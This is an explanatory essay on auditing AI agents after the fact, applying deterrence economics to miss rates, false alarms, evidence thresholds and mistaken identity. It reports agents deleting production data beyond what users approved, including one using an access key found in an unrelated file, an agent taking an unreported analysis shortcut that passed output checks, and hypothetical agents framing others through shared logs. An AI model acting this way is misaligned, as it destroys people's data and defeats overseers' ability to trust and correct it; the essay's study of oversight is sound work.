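# Detection errors and counterfactual inference in after-the-fact audits of AI behaviour

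## What an after-the-fact audit of an AI system decides

In an after-the-fact audit, an auditor examines something an AI system has already done and reaches a *finding* that the system either complied with a rule or violated it. The auditor may work for the company that built the system, the company that uses it, or a regulator, and may itself be another AI model. These audits matter more now that companies run language models as *agents*, which are models connected to tools that let them delete files, send messages, and move money, often while nobody watches.

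*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical occasion for an audit. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Someone has to work out what the agent did, whether that broke a policy, and which person or component was responsible. Nian and colleagues think most deployed agent systems do not allow a confident answer.

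An auditor can miss a violation or accuse a system that complied. Both errors change how strongly the rule constrains the system. They are more likely when the rule depends on what the system believed or what else it could have done, because the auditor cannot observe either in the outcome.

### Checks before, during and after the act

Developers test models before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with a family of models in July, includes a test for accidental data destruction. Testers planted user changes and data in the model's working environment and measured whether it could finish its task without overwriting them. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, avoided overwrites slightly less well than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but matched it on a combined measure of avoiding overwrites and finishing the task. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 takes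 substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7.

Results like these describe a tendency over many staged runs, so even a good average score cannot establish whether an agent broke a rule on one occasion. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The coding agent could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped their running processes and force-deleted the workspaces.

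A second kind of check works while the agent acts. Software sits between the model and its tools and inspects each call before it runs. Nian and colleagues report on one such gate, Aegis, which allows a call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. It stopped all 48 attacks that its developers had assembled, and it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which makes six. (The harmless calls were database queries, file reads, requests to other services and text processing. A legitimate deletion of old files would be a harder case, so six is probably a flattering number.)

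Unlike an audit, a gate can prevent harm. But it has to allow or block a call before anyone knows the outcome, with little information beyond the call itself. The auditor knows the outcome, can spend weeks on the case and can compare records from several systems, but she cannot recreate a record that nobody made.

More records do not always help, either. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh give the example of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone who wanted to check their steps had to read a 7,230-word log.

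### The server agent

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's servers. One night a disk fills up, and the service will stop if nothing changes. The agent finds a directory of old backup files and deletes them, and the service keeps running. Later an employee looks for customer data that existed only in those backups.

The company's rule is that when a reversible step is available, the agent must not delete data it has reason to think is needed. Moving the files to another disk would have been reversible. The auditor sees that the files were lost, but not how likely the agent thought it was that anyone needed them, or whether it could have moved them.

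The story is invented, but something similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent working in a test environment tried to fix a problem with its login credentials by deleting a block of cloud storage, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The storage held the live customer database, which disappeared along with its backups within nine seconds. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. The agent gave this account of its state of mind after the event and on request, and it is a poor substitute for knowing what the agent expected when it sent the command.

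The company's rule resembles real ones. The *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, notes that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, have effects that are hard or impossible to reverse. It instructs the model to "take extra care" with them. An auditor cannot tell from a missing file whether the model did so.

### From the rule to the consequence

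An audit starts from a specific version of a rule. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that four things must be fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period being audited, the records that would settle the question and who writes them, and the method for deciding from those records. The claim "Every deletion that the server agent made in March complied with version 3 of the deletion rule" could meet these requirements, whereas "Our agent is safe" specifies none of the four.

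An audit also has to establish whether the AI system did the act. In the server story nobody doubts that the agent deleted the files, but an audit can fail at this step too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeats a newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that an AI agent wiped a finished season of a Swedish competition show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor", but it kept the details private, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

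The outcome comes next, and it is usually what prompts the audit. The auditor then turns to evidence. The most important evidence is the *record*, meaning the inputs, tool calls, outputs and messages that some system stored while the agent acted, along with any reasoning the agent wrote down. Zhao and colleagues separate this from the agent's configuration, which can show what the agent could do but never what it did. For example, a list of permissions might show that the server agent had write access to a second disk, but only a log from that night could show whether it looked there.

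The EU AI Act will soon require some of these records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events, from 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and from 2 August 2028 for another. Zhao and colleagues observe that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

With the evidence in hand, the auditor makes a finding. Three consequences can follow from a finding of violation:

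- The developer can give the model a training update, so that it becomes less likely to delete files in a similar situation.
- The operator can restrict the model's use, for example by withdrawing its permission to delete anything or by requiring a person's approval first.
- The developer or the user can become liable for the harm.

The PocketOS affair led to something like the last two without a formal audit. Tom's Hardware reports that the cloud provider, Railway, revised its policies and added new guardrails, and Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Liability may also fall on someone with little control over what happened. Passi and Singh warn that users risk becoming "liability sponges", who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. A fine on the operator affects the model only if someone then changes the model, so how far each consequence alters later behaviour remains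 an open question.

### Outcome rules and conduct rules

The company wrote a *conduct rule*, which judges the agent by how it acted given what it believed and what it could do. It could have written a much simpler *outcome rule*, such as "cause no data loss", which judges the agent by what happened.

Under an outcome rule, the auditor is nearly done once she has confirmed the loss and traced it to the agent. She has more to establish under the conduct rule: that the agent deleted the files, that it had reason to think someone needed them, and that a reversible step was available. The first element is in the log. The second concerns the agent's *belief at the time*, meaning the probabilities it gave to the consequences of its options when it acted. The third concerns its *option set*, the actions it could take and knew about.

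The agent could have caused the same loss while complying with the rule or while violating it. If the files carried an expired retention date and the agent estimated a one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone needed them, it complied. If it had read a message that the billing team still used those backups, and a second disk was half empty, it violated the rule. If it had read the message but every other disk was full, it complied, unless waking an engineer counts as a reversible step, which the rule doesn't specify.

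The phrase "has reason to think" is also ambiguous. It could mean the probability the agent actually assigned, or the probability a careful agent would have assigned with the same information. The second reading is easier to audit because the auditor only has to establish what information the agent had, though she still cannot infer that from the loss.

An action can violate an outcome rule but not a conduct rule, or the reverse. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* relays a developer's account, from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, of an agent that he had told to work on copies and leave the originals alone. While clearing out a test environment, the agent deleted 48,218 live files. The environment contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point somewhere else, and the agent followed them to the real files. The deletion plainly violates the rule "cause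 no data loss", but whether it violates the conduct rule depends on whether the agent had reason to suspect that the folders were pointers.

Passi and Singh found the reverse in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The result fell within the accepted tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed it. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

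Outcome rules also let the verdict depend on what other people do afterwards. The agent caused a data loss on the day, but Railway later restored PocketOS's data, apparently in full. After that, an outcome rule would arguably no longer count a data loss against the agent, even though its conduct was the same.

That dependence on luck is the main objection to outcome rules. Another is that an agent under a strict ban on data loss has a motive to let the disk fill and the service stop, since a crash breaks no rule about data. But auditors can apply outcome rules with little effort and few disputes, and the rules give the agent a reason to find out what it does not know. A conduct rule excuses bad luck, but to apply it the auditor needs facts that she may be unable to recover.

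Some rules about conduct avoid this difficulty because an auditor can check them from the record without judging what the agent believed. Nian and colleagues concentrate on such rules, which they call structural policies. One example is a requirement that a user approve a certain tool call beforehand. The company could immediately adopt a policy that requires an engineer's approval for every deletion. But it would then need an engineer available at all hours, and most companies give an agent this job to avoid that.

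### Four possible results

For any rule, the agent either violated it or did not, and the auditor either flags the act or does not. The table shows the four combinations, with invented numbers for 1,000 audited deletions.

| | Auditor flags the act | Auditor does not flag the act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent violated the rule** | Caught violation: 40 | Missed violation: 10 | 50 |
| **Agent complied** | False alarm: 19 | Correct clearance: 931 | 950 |

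The *miss rate*, β, is the share of audited violations that the audit fails to flag. Here it is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The *false alarm rate*, α, is the share of audited compliant acts that the audit flags as violations. Here it is 19 out of 950, or 2%. Together, these rates determine how much larger a penalty a violator can expect than a complier.

The auditor in this example made 59 accusations and 19 of them were false, so the chance that a given accusation is wrong is 32%. This is much higher than α, though the two are easy to confuse. The difference comes from the *base rate*, the share of all acts that are violations before any audit. If the 1,000 deletions are a fair sample, the base rate is 5%, so compliant acts outnumber violations by 19 to 1 and even a small α produces many false accusations.

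Real base rates can be far lower. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. An audit of 100,000 such turns with a false alarm rate of 1.2%, the Aegis gate's rate, would flag about 1,200 compliant turns and at most nine violations. Some of those nine may be false alarms too, because the forecast rests on automatic labels that OpenAI concedes may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

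The table has no column for "cannot tell", though auditors will often want one. Nian and colleagues allow a third verdict, *undecidable*, for cases where the record lacks something that the rule depends on. If no system logged the free space on the other disks that night, even a very large log may not show whether the agent could have moved the files. But the company still has to decide whether to retrain the agent or leave it alone. Treating undecidable cases as compliance raises β, because the violations among them become misses, while treating them as violations raises α.

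The miss rate also leaves out every violation that nobody audits. Suppose the server agent deletes backups that it has good reason to think are needed, and by luck no one ever asks for them. The agent has broken the conduct rule, but no loss prompts an audit. A company that investigates only after losses will see none of these cases, however careful its auditors are. The share of violations among the deletions it audits will differ from the share among all the agent's deletions, so it cannot take the base rate directly from its own audit files.

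## How missed violations and false alarms weaken a penalty

Economists who study how mistaken verdicts affect people's willingness to break rules usually start from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats crime as an ordinary economic choice. In this model, a person breaks a rule when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which for someone indifferent to risk is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

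The same reasoning applies to an AI system if its behaviour depends on something that responds to penalties. That could be the company that decides how freely the server agent may delete files, or the agent itself if training has taught it to avoid what auditors punish, though training adds complications. This section refers to whichever one responds to penalties as the actor.

### The penalty gap

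Suppose an actor can gain g points by violating a rule. An auditor reviews the act with probability a, the *audit rate*, and a finding of violation carries a penalty of F points. If the auditor never errs, a violator expects to lose aF points and a complier expects to lose nothing. With a = 0.2 and F = 100, the violator's expected loss is 20 points, so the penalty deters every violation that gains less than 20 points.

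Real auditors have a miss rate β and a false alarm rate α. A violator pays only if an audit takes place and the auditor doesn't miss the violation, so its expected penalty falls to a(1 − β)F. A complier pays if an audit takes place and the auditor raises a false alarm, so its expected penalty rises from zero to aαF. The actor's choice depends on the difference:

a(1 − β)F − aαF = aF(1 − α − β) = aFJ

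This difference is the *penalty gap*. J, which equals 1 − α − β, is *net detection*, the share of violations the audit flags minus the share of compliant acts it flags. Statisticians call it Youden's index. The penalty deters a violation when g is below aFJ.

If α is 0.05 and β is 0.30, then J is 0.65. A violator expects to lose 14 points and a complier expects to lose 1, so the gap is 13 instead of 20. An actor who would gain 15 points from a shortcut would comply under a perfect audit but takes the shortcut under this one. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, derive the same condition for courts, assuming that every act is judged, so a equals 1.

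Both errors carry the same weight in J. Misses lower the expected penalty for violating, false alarms raise the expected penalty for complying, and the actor's choice depends only on the difference between the two. The economist Ivan Png published this result in 1986, and Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, describe it as the conventional view. They add that, at the margin, one more wrongful conviction leads as many people to commit crimes as one more wrongful acquittal.

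A one-point rise in the false-alarm rate α weakens the penalty as much as a one-point rise in the miss rate β, but one extra false alarm usually weakens it less than one extra miss. Of the 1,000 audited deletions, 50 were violations. One extra false accusation among the 950 compliant deletions raises α by about a tenth of a percentage point, while one extra miss among the 50 violations raises β by two points and so weakens the penalty 19 times as much. When violations are rare, an auditor who compares raw counts of the two errors will overrate the damage that false alarms do to deterrence.

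J falls to zero when the auditor flags compliant acts as often as violations. This happens if the auditor tosses a coin, which makes α and β both 0.5. It also happens if the auditor flags everything, which catches every violator but deters nobody because complying doesn't avoid the penalty. Raising the penalty F doesn't help in either case, because the gap in expected penalty between violating and complying is F multiplied by zero.

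J can also be negative, for example when an auditor is suspicious of any doubt the server agent wrote down. A careful agent notes that somebody might need the files and moves them to another disk, while a careless one deletes them without comment. If the auditor flags 30% of the careful acts and 20% of the careless ones, J is −0.10. With a = 0.2 and F = 100, an actor expects to lose 2 points more by complying than by violating, and a heavier penalty increases that difference.

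### Raising the penalty

As long as J is positive, a large enough penalty can make up for the errors. To deter a gain g, F must exceed g multiplied by 1/(aJ), the *penalty multiplier*. The multiplier is 5 for a perfect auditor who examines a fifth of all acts. If J is 0.65 instead, the multiplier is about 7.7, and F must rise from 100 to about 154 to restore the gap to 20.

Even a complier expects to lose aαF, which becomes gα/J when F is set to g/(aJ). In the example, this expected loss rises from 1 point to about 1.5. Because the audit rate cancels out, a company that audits more often and lowers the penalty to match doesn't change the complier's expected loss, but spreads it over more and smaller penalties.

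The table shows what it takes to deter a gain of 20 points at an audit rate of 0.2.

| False alarm rate α | Miss rate β | Net detection J | Penalty needed | Complier's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 154 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 154 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 154 | 9.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 60 |

Three of these auditors have the same J and need the same penalty, but an actor that obeys the rule expects to lose nothing under one of them and 9.2 points under another. With J at 0.10, an obedient actor expects to lose three times what it could have gained by breaking the rule. Equal increases in the two error rates therefore weaken deterrence equally but affect obedient actors very differently. This matters to an auditor deciding how much evidence to demand, since demanding more reduces false alarms but increases misses.

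An actor in that position may prefer not to act. If the server agent's honest work is worth less than 60 points each time, the company will switch the agent off and have an engineer clear the disks by hand. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, cites Png's example of riding a motorcycle. If courts misjudge how carefully people ride, their errors work like a tax on riding. The obvious remedy is a subsidy, as the title of Png's article, *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error*, suggests. Paying every actor gα/J for taking part, whether or not it complies, cancels the complier's loss and leaves the gap unchanged. Few companies seem likely to pay their software suppliers on this basis.

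So far the actor has also had only two options, to comply or to violate. Drawing on earlier work on accident law and vague legal standards, Lando shows that when actors can choose how carefully to comply, errors can produce too much caution as well as too little. A driver who worries about a faulty speed camera can drive well below the limit. Similarly, the server agent could copy every file twice before deleting anything. Suppose this lowers its payoff by half a point and cuts its false alarm rate from 5% to 1%. At a penalty of 154, its expected total loss is then about 0.8 points, against 1.5 for ordinary compliance, so it makes the copies even if nobody benefits from them. Lando notes that if verdicts are so noisy that extra care hardly changes them, actors go back to taking too little care.

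The penalty F also has an upper limit. A company cannot pay a fine larger than everything it owns, and switching off an agent cannot be repeated to increase the penalty.

### When violators and compliers face different audit rates

The gap equals aFJ only if the auditor examines compliant acts and violations equally often. Companies that investigate after losses do not work like that. If a_V is the audit rate for violations and a_C is the rate for compliant acts, the penalty gap becomes:

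F[a_V(1 − β) − a_Cα]

Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, dispute the conventional view partly because, as a 2015 version of the paper explains, a court is generally less likely to hear a case against someone who acted lawfully. If only harm can lead to a penalty and the lawful act rules out harm, there is no case and so no false alarm. Polinsky and Shavell (1989), in *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law*, had already treated error and litigation together. In private law, somebody has to sue before a court can miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

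Suppose auditors examine 20% of the server agent's violations but only 2% of its compliant acts, because moving files to another disk rarely leads to a complaint. With F at 100 and the same error rates as before, the gap is 13.9 points, compared with 14 if there were no false alarms. Raising β by one percentage point now shrinks the gap ten times as much as raising α by one point. False alarms matter more under the company's conduct rule, which allows an agent to delete files that it has good reason to think nobody needs. The agent will sometimes be wrong, and those compliant deletions will cause losses and attract audits, which give false alarms more chances to narrow the gap.

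Complying can make an audit more likely. Suppose the agent complies by asking an engineer to approve each deletion, and auditors read the log of these requests. If they examine 80% of the approved deletions and 5% of the others, the gap is −0.5 percentage points. The auditor is as accurate as before, with J at 0.65, but the agent does slightly better by not asking. With these error rates, the gap disappears once compliant acts are audited at 14 times the rate of violations.

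### Blaming the wrong agent

Lando's main objection to the conventional view concerns *mistakes of identity*, in which a court punishes one person for something another person did. In a *mistake about the act*, the court has the right person but misjudges what he did. With speeding fines, for example, the police may measure a driver's speed wrongly, which is a mistake about the act, or misread a number plate and fine somebody else, which is a mistake of identity.

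A driver can be wrongly recorded as speeding only if he keeps to the limit, but he can receive another driver's fine whether he speeds or not. Let i be the chance that an actor is blamed for someone else's violation. If auditors never mistake compliance for a violation, a violator expects to lose a(1 − β)F + iF and a complier expects to lose iF. The difference is a(1 − β)F, which does not depend on i. On this view, mistakes of identity are unfair and costly but have no direct effect on deterrence.

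Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that whenever someone is convicted of another person's crime, the guilty person goes free. In their example, the fine is $50 and a criminal's chance of conviction is 0.5, so the law deters anyone who stands to gain less than $25. If innocent people also face a 0.1 chance of conviction for crimes that never happened, the threshold falls to $20. By Lando's reasoning, a 0.1 chance of being convicted of someone else's crime would leave the threshold at $25. But if these mistaken convictions reduce a criminal's chance of correct conviction to 0.4, the threshold again falls to $20.

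The disagreement is largely about what would have happened without the mistake. Lando had considered that a wrongful conviction might end an investigation that would have found the offender, but he thought the effect was small. If courts convict the wrong person for one crime in ten, and police would otherwise have found the offender in 30% of those cases, eliminating all these mistakes would raise an offender's chance of punishment by only three percentage points.

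A deployment with several AI agents looks more like Garoupa and Rizzolli's case. Suppose four agents share a server and use the same access key. The log shows that one of them deleted the backups, but not which one. When auditors investigate, they name the right agent 70% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other three at random. With a = 0.2 and F = 100, the expected penalty is 14 points for the agent that deleted the backups and 2 points for each of the three innocent agents.

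None of the three can avoid that 2-point loss by behaving well, so it does not reduce their reason to comply. Lando is right that there is no false alarm term, and the gap is 14. If each agent had its own key and the auditors made no other errors, the gap would be 20. The guilty agent escapes the 6-point difference, which falls on the other three instead. When the list of suspects is closed and the verdict must name one of them, each wrong name replaces the right one, so β accounts for the whole loss of deterrence.

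Lando's argument also depends on there being many suspects. He considers the idea that a known criminal might as well mug a passer-by, because if he doesn't, someone else may, and the police may suspect him anyway. With ten other suspects in the neighbourhood, a 50% chance that one of them commits the crime and a 10% chance that somebody is wrongly convicted, Lando puts the criminal's risk at only 0.005. The risk to each suspect is larger when there are only four agents on one server. If an agent leaves the full disk alone and there is a 50% chance that one of the others deletes the backups instead, holding back loses the agent 1 point on average, which cuts its gap from 14 to 13.

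The result also depends on who bears the penalty. If all four agents run the same model and the consequence is a training update to that model, it doesn't matter which copy the auditor names, and the gap is 20 again. If the agents come from four suppliers and the consequence is a fine, it matters a great deal which one the auditor names. Mistakes of identity also affect the gap when a consequence can happen only once, as Garoupa and Rizzolli point out in a footnote. An operator cannot withdraw the same permission twice, so an agent likely to lose it because of another agent's violation has less to lose by committing its own. If the chance of that is 6%, the gap of 14 shrinks to about 13.2.

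An agent might also frame another agent. Lando accepts that avoiding wrongful convictions matters more for deterrence when offenders frame other people, though he thinks framing is rare. Framing may be easier for software agents that can write to the same log. Even without framing, each violation puts bystanders at risk of wrongful conviction. *How does the probability of wrongful conviction affect the standard of proof?* treats this risk as a harm that offenders impose on others and finds that mistaken identity makes under-deterrence worse.

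False alarms of either kind can also reduce F itself if part of the penalty is a bad reputation. In the model of *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less informative, so people hold it less against the person who has it. A customer who knew that 32% of a company's findings against AI agents were wrong would presumably discount the next one. False alarms could instead strengthen deterrence if onlookers can't tell which findings are false. Isaac Ehrlich suggested in 1982 that people may mistake wrongful convictions for correct ones and conclude that the law catches more criminals than it does.

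### Laboratory tests on people

Court records are a poor test of these predictions because nobody knows how many convictions are wrong. Rizzolli and Stanca instead set the error rates themselves, in a laboratory experiment with 192 undergraduates in Milan. Each student could steal €10 from an anonymous partner. A computer then checked every decision, at error rates the students knew, and fined those it judged guilty €10. Students who stole kept the money even if they were fined.

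In the first study, 48 students with €10 of their own made the choice under several combinations of error rates. With no errors, a thief gained €10 and was fined €10, and 29.2% stole anyway. The share rose to 81.3% when the computer missed half the thefts, 86.5% when it fined half the honest students, and 77.1% when both error rates were 25%. Net detection was 0.5 in all three cases with errors, so stealing gained a student €5 on average. Some of the rise comes from setting the fine equal to the gain, which meant that any error made theft profitable on average. The experiment therefore cannot show how people respond to errors when the fine is larger than the gain.

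The difference between 81.3% and 86.5% was only marginally significant. Rizzolli and Stanca found a larger difference in a second study, in which 144 new students each made a single choice. They had expected a difference because weighting the two errors equally assumes that people care only about average payoffs. When the computer misses half the thefts, an honest student keeps €10 and a thief ends up with €10 or €20. When it fines half the honest students, a thief always ends up with €10 and an honest student with €10 or nothing. Theft raises the average payoff by €5 in both cases, but in the second it also removes the risk of ending up with nothing, which appeals to people who dislike risk.

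To check this explanation, they changed how much money students started with:

| Starting money | Error | Honest student ends with | Thief ends with | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | Half of thefts missed | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75.0% |
| €10 | Half of honest students fined | €0 or €10 | €10 | 91.7% |
| €0 | Half of thefts missed | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94.4% |
| €20 | Half of honest students fined | €10 or €20 | €20 | 77.8% |

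Theft was common when the stakes were between €0 and €10 and less common when they were between €10 and €20, whichever error the computer made. So the students did not seem to mind false alarms as such. With 36 students in each group, the gap between 75.0% and 91.7% is only six people, but the changes in starting money make the explanation fairly convincing. A large company with thousands of audited agents has less reason to fear a single fine than a student with €10, so equal weights on the two errors probably predict its behaviour better.

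A larger experiment found no difference between the effects of missed violations and false alarms. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, put 390 first-year economics students in Copenhagen into groups of five and gave each student 20 points. Every point a student put into a common pot gave each member of the group 0.3 points, so a student gained 0.7 by keeping it. A fine then took either 0.8 or 0.6 of each point kept, so only the higher fine made keeping points a losing choice.

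Without errors, the higher fine raised contributions from 24% of the students' points to 86%. The lower fine roughly doubled contributions, though a purely selfish player should have ignored it. Markussen and colleagues then introduced either false alarms or misses, at a rate of 25% or 50%. Even the 25% rate cuts the effective fine from 0.8 to 0.6, which is too low to deter a selfish player. Contributions fell, and they fell further at the higher error rate. False alarms and misses did equal harm. Errors also reduced contributions under the lower fine of 0.6, although theory predicted no effect because nobody should have been contributing. The condition that g must be below aFJ sets a sharp cut-off, but these students responded to incentives on both sides of it.

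Markussen and colleagues also let the groups bid to swap one error for the other. Students bid more to get rid of false alarms than misses. For the same behaviour, a player expects to earn less under false alarms than under misses, by as much as 8 points out of 20 at the higher fine and error rate, and this difference fully accounted for the bids. When 190 of the students judged how fair the errors seemed to others, 58% rated false alarms unfair or very unfair and 45% said the same of misses, but these ratings had no visible effect on their bids.

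In both experiments a computer imposed the fines. Markussen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Dickson, Gordon and Huber in which one participant decided whom to punish, using information that could be wrong. Over repeated rounds, cooperation declined faster when that information could make cooperators look guilty than when it could make free riders look innocent. The participants in charge punished less often when they risked punishing a cooperator, so the possibility of false alarms probably also led to more misses.

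## How strict an audit should be

An auditor can reduce false alarms by raising her *evidence threshold*, the strength of evidence she requires before flagging an act, but she will then miss more violations. The right threshold depends on whether she wants to deter violations or avoid wrong findings, and these aims call for very different audits when violations are rare.

Suppose the auditor of the server agent combines her findings into a single score. A message from the billing team adds a lot to the score if the agent opened it an hour before the deletion, but little if it sat unread in a shared inbox. Violations tend to score higher than compliant deletions, but the scores overlap, so no threshold separates them completely.

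The strength of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the share of violations that produce it divided by the share of compliant acts that produce it. If 10% of violations and 5% of compliant acts leave a particular pattern in the log, the pattern's ratio is 2. The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows that ranking evidence by this ratio minimizes misses for any given false alarm rate. An audit's score should therefore rise with the ratio, and choosing a threshold means choosing the lowest ratio at which an act is classed as a violation.

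### Two thresholds

With the audit rate and the penalty fixed, the penalty gap is largest where net detection J is largest. If the auditor raises her threshold slightly, she stops flagging a thin slice of acts. When the ratio in that slice is above 1, the slice holds a larger share of the violations than of the compliant acts, so J falls. When the ratio is below 1, J rises. J therefore peaks at a ratio of exactly 1, where violations and compliant acts are equally likely to produce the evidence. The base rate plays no part, because J compares a share of violations with a share of compliant acts and ignores how many there are of each. (This assumes equal audit rates. If auditors examine violations ten times as often as compliant acts, the gap peaks at a ratio of 0.1.)

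An auditor who wants to minimise the cost of wrong findings does need the base rate, π. Let a false alarm cost C_fp and a miss cost C_fn. The expected cost per audited act is:

(1 − π)αC_fp + πβC_fn

Flagging a given piece of evidence risks a false alarm in proportion to (1 − π)C_fp, and ignoring it risks a miss in proportion to πC_fn. She should flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds:

(1 − π)C_fp / (πC_fn)

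If the two errors cost the same and 1% of acts are violations, this is 99.

To compare the two thresholds, suppose the scores of compliant acts and violations follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means 1.5 standard deviations apart. The auditor examines 100,000 acts, of which 1,000 are violations. The last two rows use the earlier example, in which the company audits a fifth of all acts and wants to deter violations that gain 20 points.

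| | Flag above a ratio of 1 | Flag above a ratio of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, out of 1,000 | 773 | 10 |
| Compliant acts flagged, out of 99,000 | 22,436 | 7 |
| Share of flagged acts that are violations | 3% | 60% |
| Net detection J | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Penalty needed | 183 | about 9,700 |
| Complier's expected loss | 8.3 | 0.13 |

The lower threshold deters best, but 97% of its accusations are false. It produces about 22,700 errors, while the higher threshold produces just under 1,000, almost all of them misses. An auditor who cleared every act would make exactly 1,000 errors, so the higher threshold produces only three or four fewer, and it deters almost nothing. The two thresholds coincide if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which might be true for an agent that can wipe a hospital's records but not for one that tidies a test server.

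The strict audit does better in the last row, if the company can impose a penalty of 9,700 points. Compliers are then almost never penalised, but those who are lose 53 times as many points as they would under the lenient audit.

### The burden of proof

Courts face the same choice when they decide how strong a case must be. American civil courts usually require that a violation be more likely than not. In *Deterrence versus judicial error*, Demougin and Fluet (2005) argue that, given the rules of evidence, this common-law standard may well give people the strongest incentive to behave, though it does not minimise expected error. They interpret the higher standard in civil-law countries as a compromise between providing incentives and avoiding error.

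Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, takes "more likely than not" to include the base rate, which makes it the threshold that minimises errors when both kinds are equally bad. A court that applies this rule strictly can convict people on evidence that favours them. In one of Kaplow's examples, 200 harmful acts and 25 benign ones come to court. A certain piece of evidence appears in 2% of the harmful cases and 8% of the benign ones, so it is four times as likely if the defendant is innocent. But it appears in four harmful cases and only two benign ones, so an act with this evidence is still more likely than not to be harmful. Much of the difference between Kaplow's view and that of Demougin and Fluet seems to come from whether the court counts base rates.

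Kaplow would set the threshold by its effects on behaviour. He considers people who could do something harmful and others who could do something benign that looks similar. A lower threshold deters some of the first group but *chills* some of the second, who give up a worthwhile activity because a court might punish them. In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011), he finds that including the second group gives very different results from models in which people choose only whether to commit a harmful act.

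The benefit of a lower threshold is the number of harmful acts it deters multiplied by the net gain from deterring each one. Suppose a harmful act does 300 of harm, and a lower threshold raises the expected penalty for it from 100 to 110 and the expected penalty for a benign act from 10 to 12. The people newly deterred from the harmful act would have gained about 105 from it, so society gains about 195 for each harmful act deterred. Society loses about 11 for each benign act chilled, so deterring one harmful act is worth chilling as many as 17 benign ones. The answer changes if penalties are already high. If the same increases start from 275 for the harmful act and 60 for the benign one, the gain per act is about 20 and the loss about 61.

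An auditor would also have to know how many actors are close to changing their minds at the current penalties. Kaplow concedes that such facts are hard to establish, but he objects that the usual standards don't require them and treat the mix of cases as fixed, even though the threshold changes that mix. For example, the strict audit in the table has a J of 0.01. With a penalty of 100, the gap is 0.2 points, so violations would probably not stay at 1%. If they rose to 10%, the error-minimising ratio would drop from 99 to 9 and J would rise to about 0.22.

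A stricter threshold can even increase the number of false accusations when harm triggers an investigation. Suppose auditors investigate every data loss and examine ten innocent agents each time. With 100 losses and a false alarm rate of 2%, they wrongly accuse 20 agents. If a stricter threshold cuts the rate to 1.5% but weakens deterrence, so that losses rise to 160, they wrongly accuse 24.

### A cheap screen and a full inquiry

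An auditor can avoid part of the trade-off by working in two stages. A company can't afford a full inquiry into 100,000 deletions, but an automatic screen can pick out the suspicious ones for closer review. Similarly, in Kaplow's model of law enforcement, police or inspectors bring some people in, and a court then weighs the evidence.

The lenient audit above, with its threshold at a ratio of 1, could serve as a screen before a full inquiry. Assume that the full inquiry flags 95% of violations and 1% of compliant acts, and that the audit reports a violation only if both stages flag the act. If the stages err independently, their rates multiply, so together they flag 0.773 × 0.95, or 73.5%, of violations and 0.227 × 0.01, or 0.23%, of compliant acts.

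| Arrangement | Violations flagged | Compliant acts flagged | J | Share of findings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 77.3% | 22.7% | 0.55 | 3% |
| Full inquiry into every act | 95% | 1% | 0.94 | 49% |
| Both, with independent errors | 73.5% | 0.23% | 0.73 | 77% |
| Both, with errors that overlap as far as possible | 77.3% | 1% | 0.76 | 44% |

The screen cuts the number of inquiries from 100,000 to about 23,200. It also raises the base rate among the acts that reach the inquiry from 1% to 3.3%, so the inquiry needs a likelihood ratio above 29, instead of 99, to make a violation more likely than not. The screen misses 227 violations, which no later inquiry can recover, so its threshold for flagging acts should be low. If the company lowers the threshold until the screen flags half of all compliant acts, the screen also flags 93% of violations and J rises to 0.88 with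 independent errors, but the inquiry then has to examine about half of all deletions.

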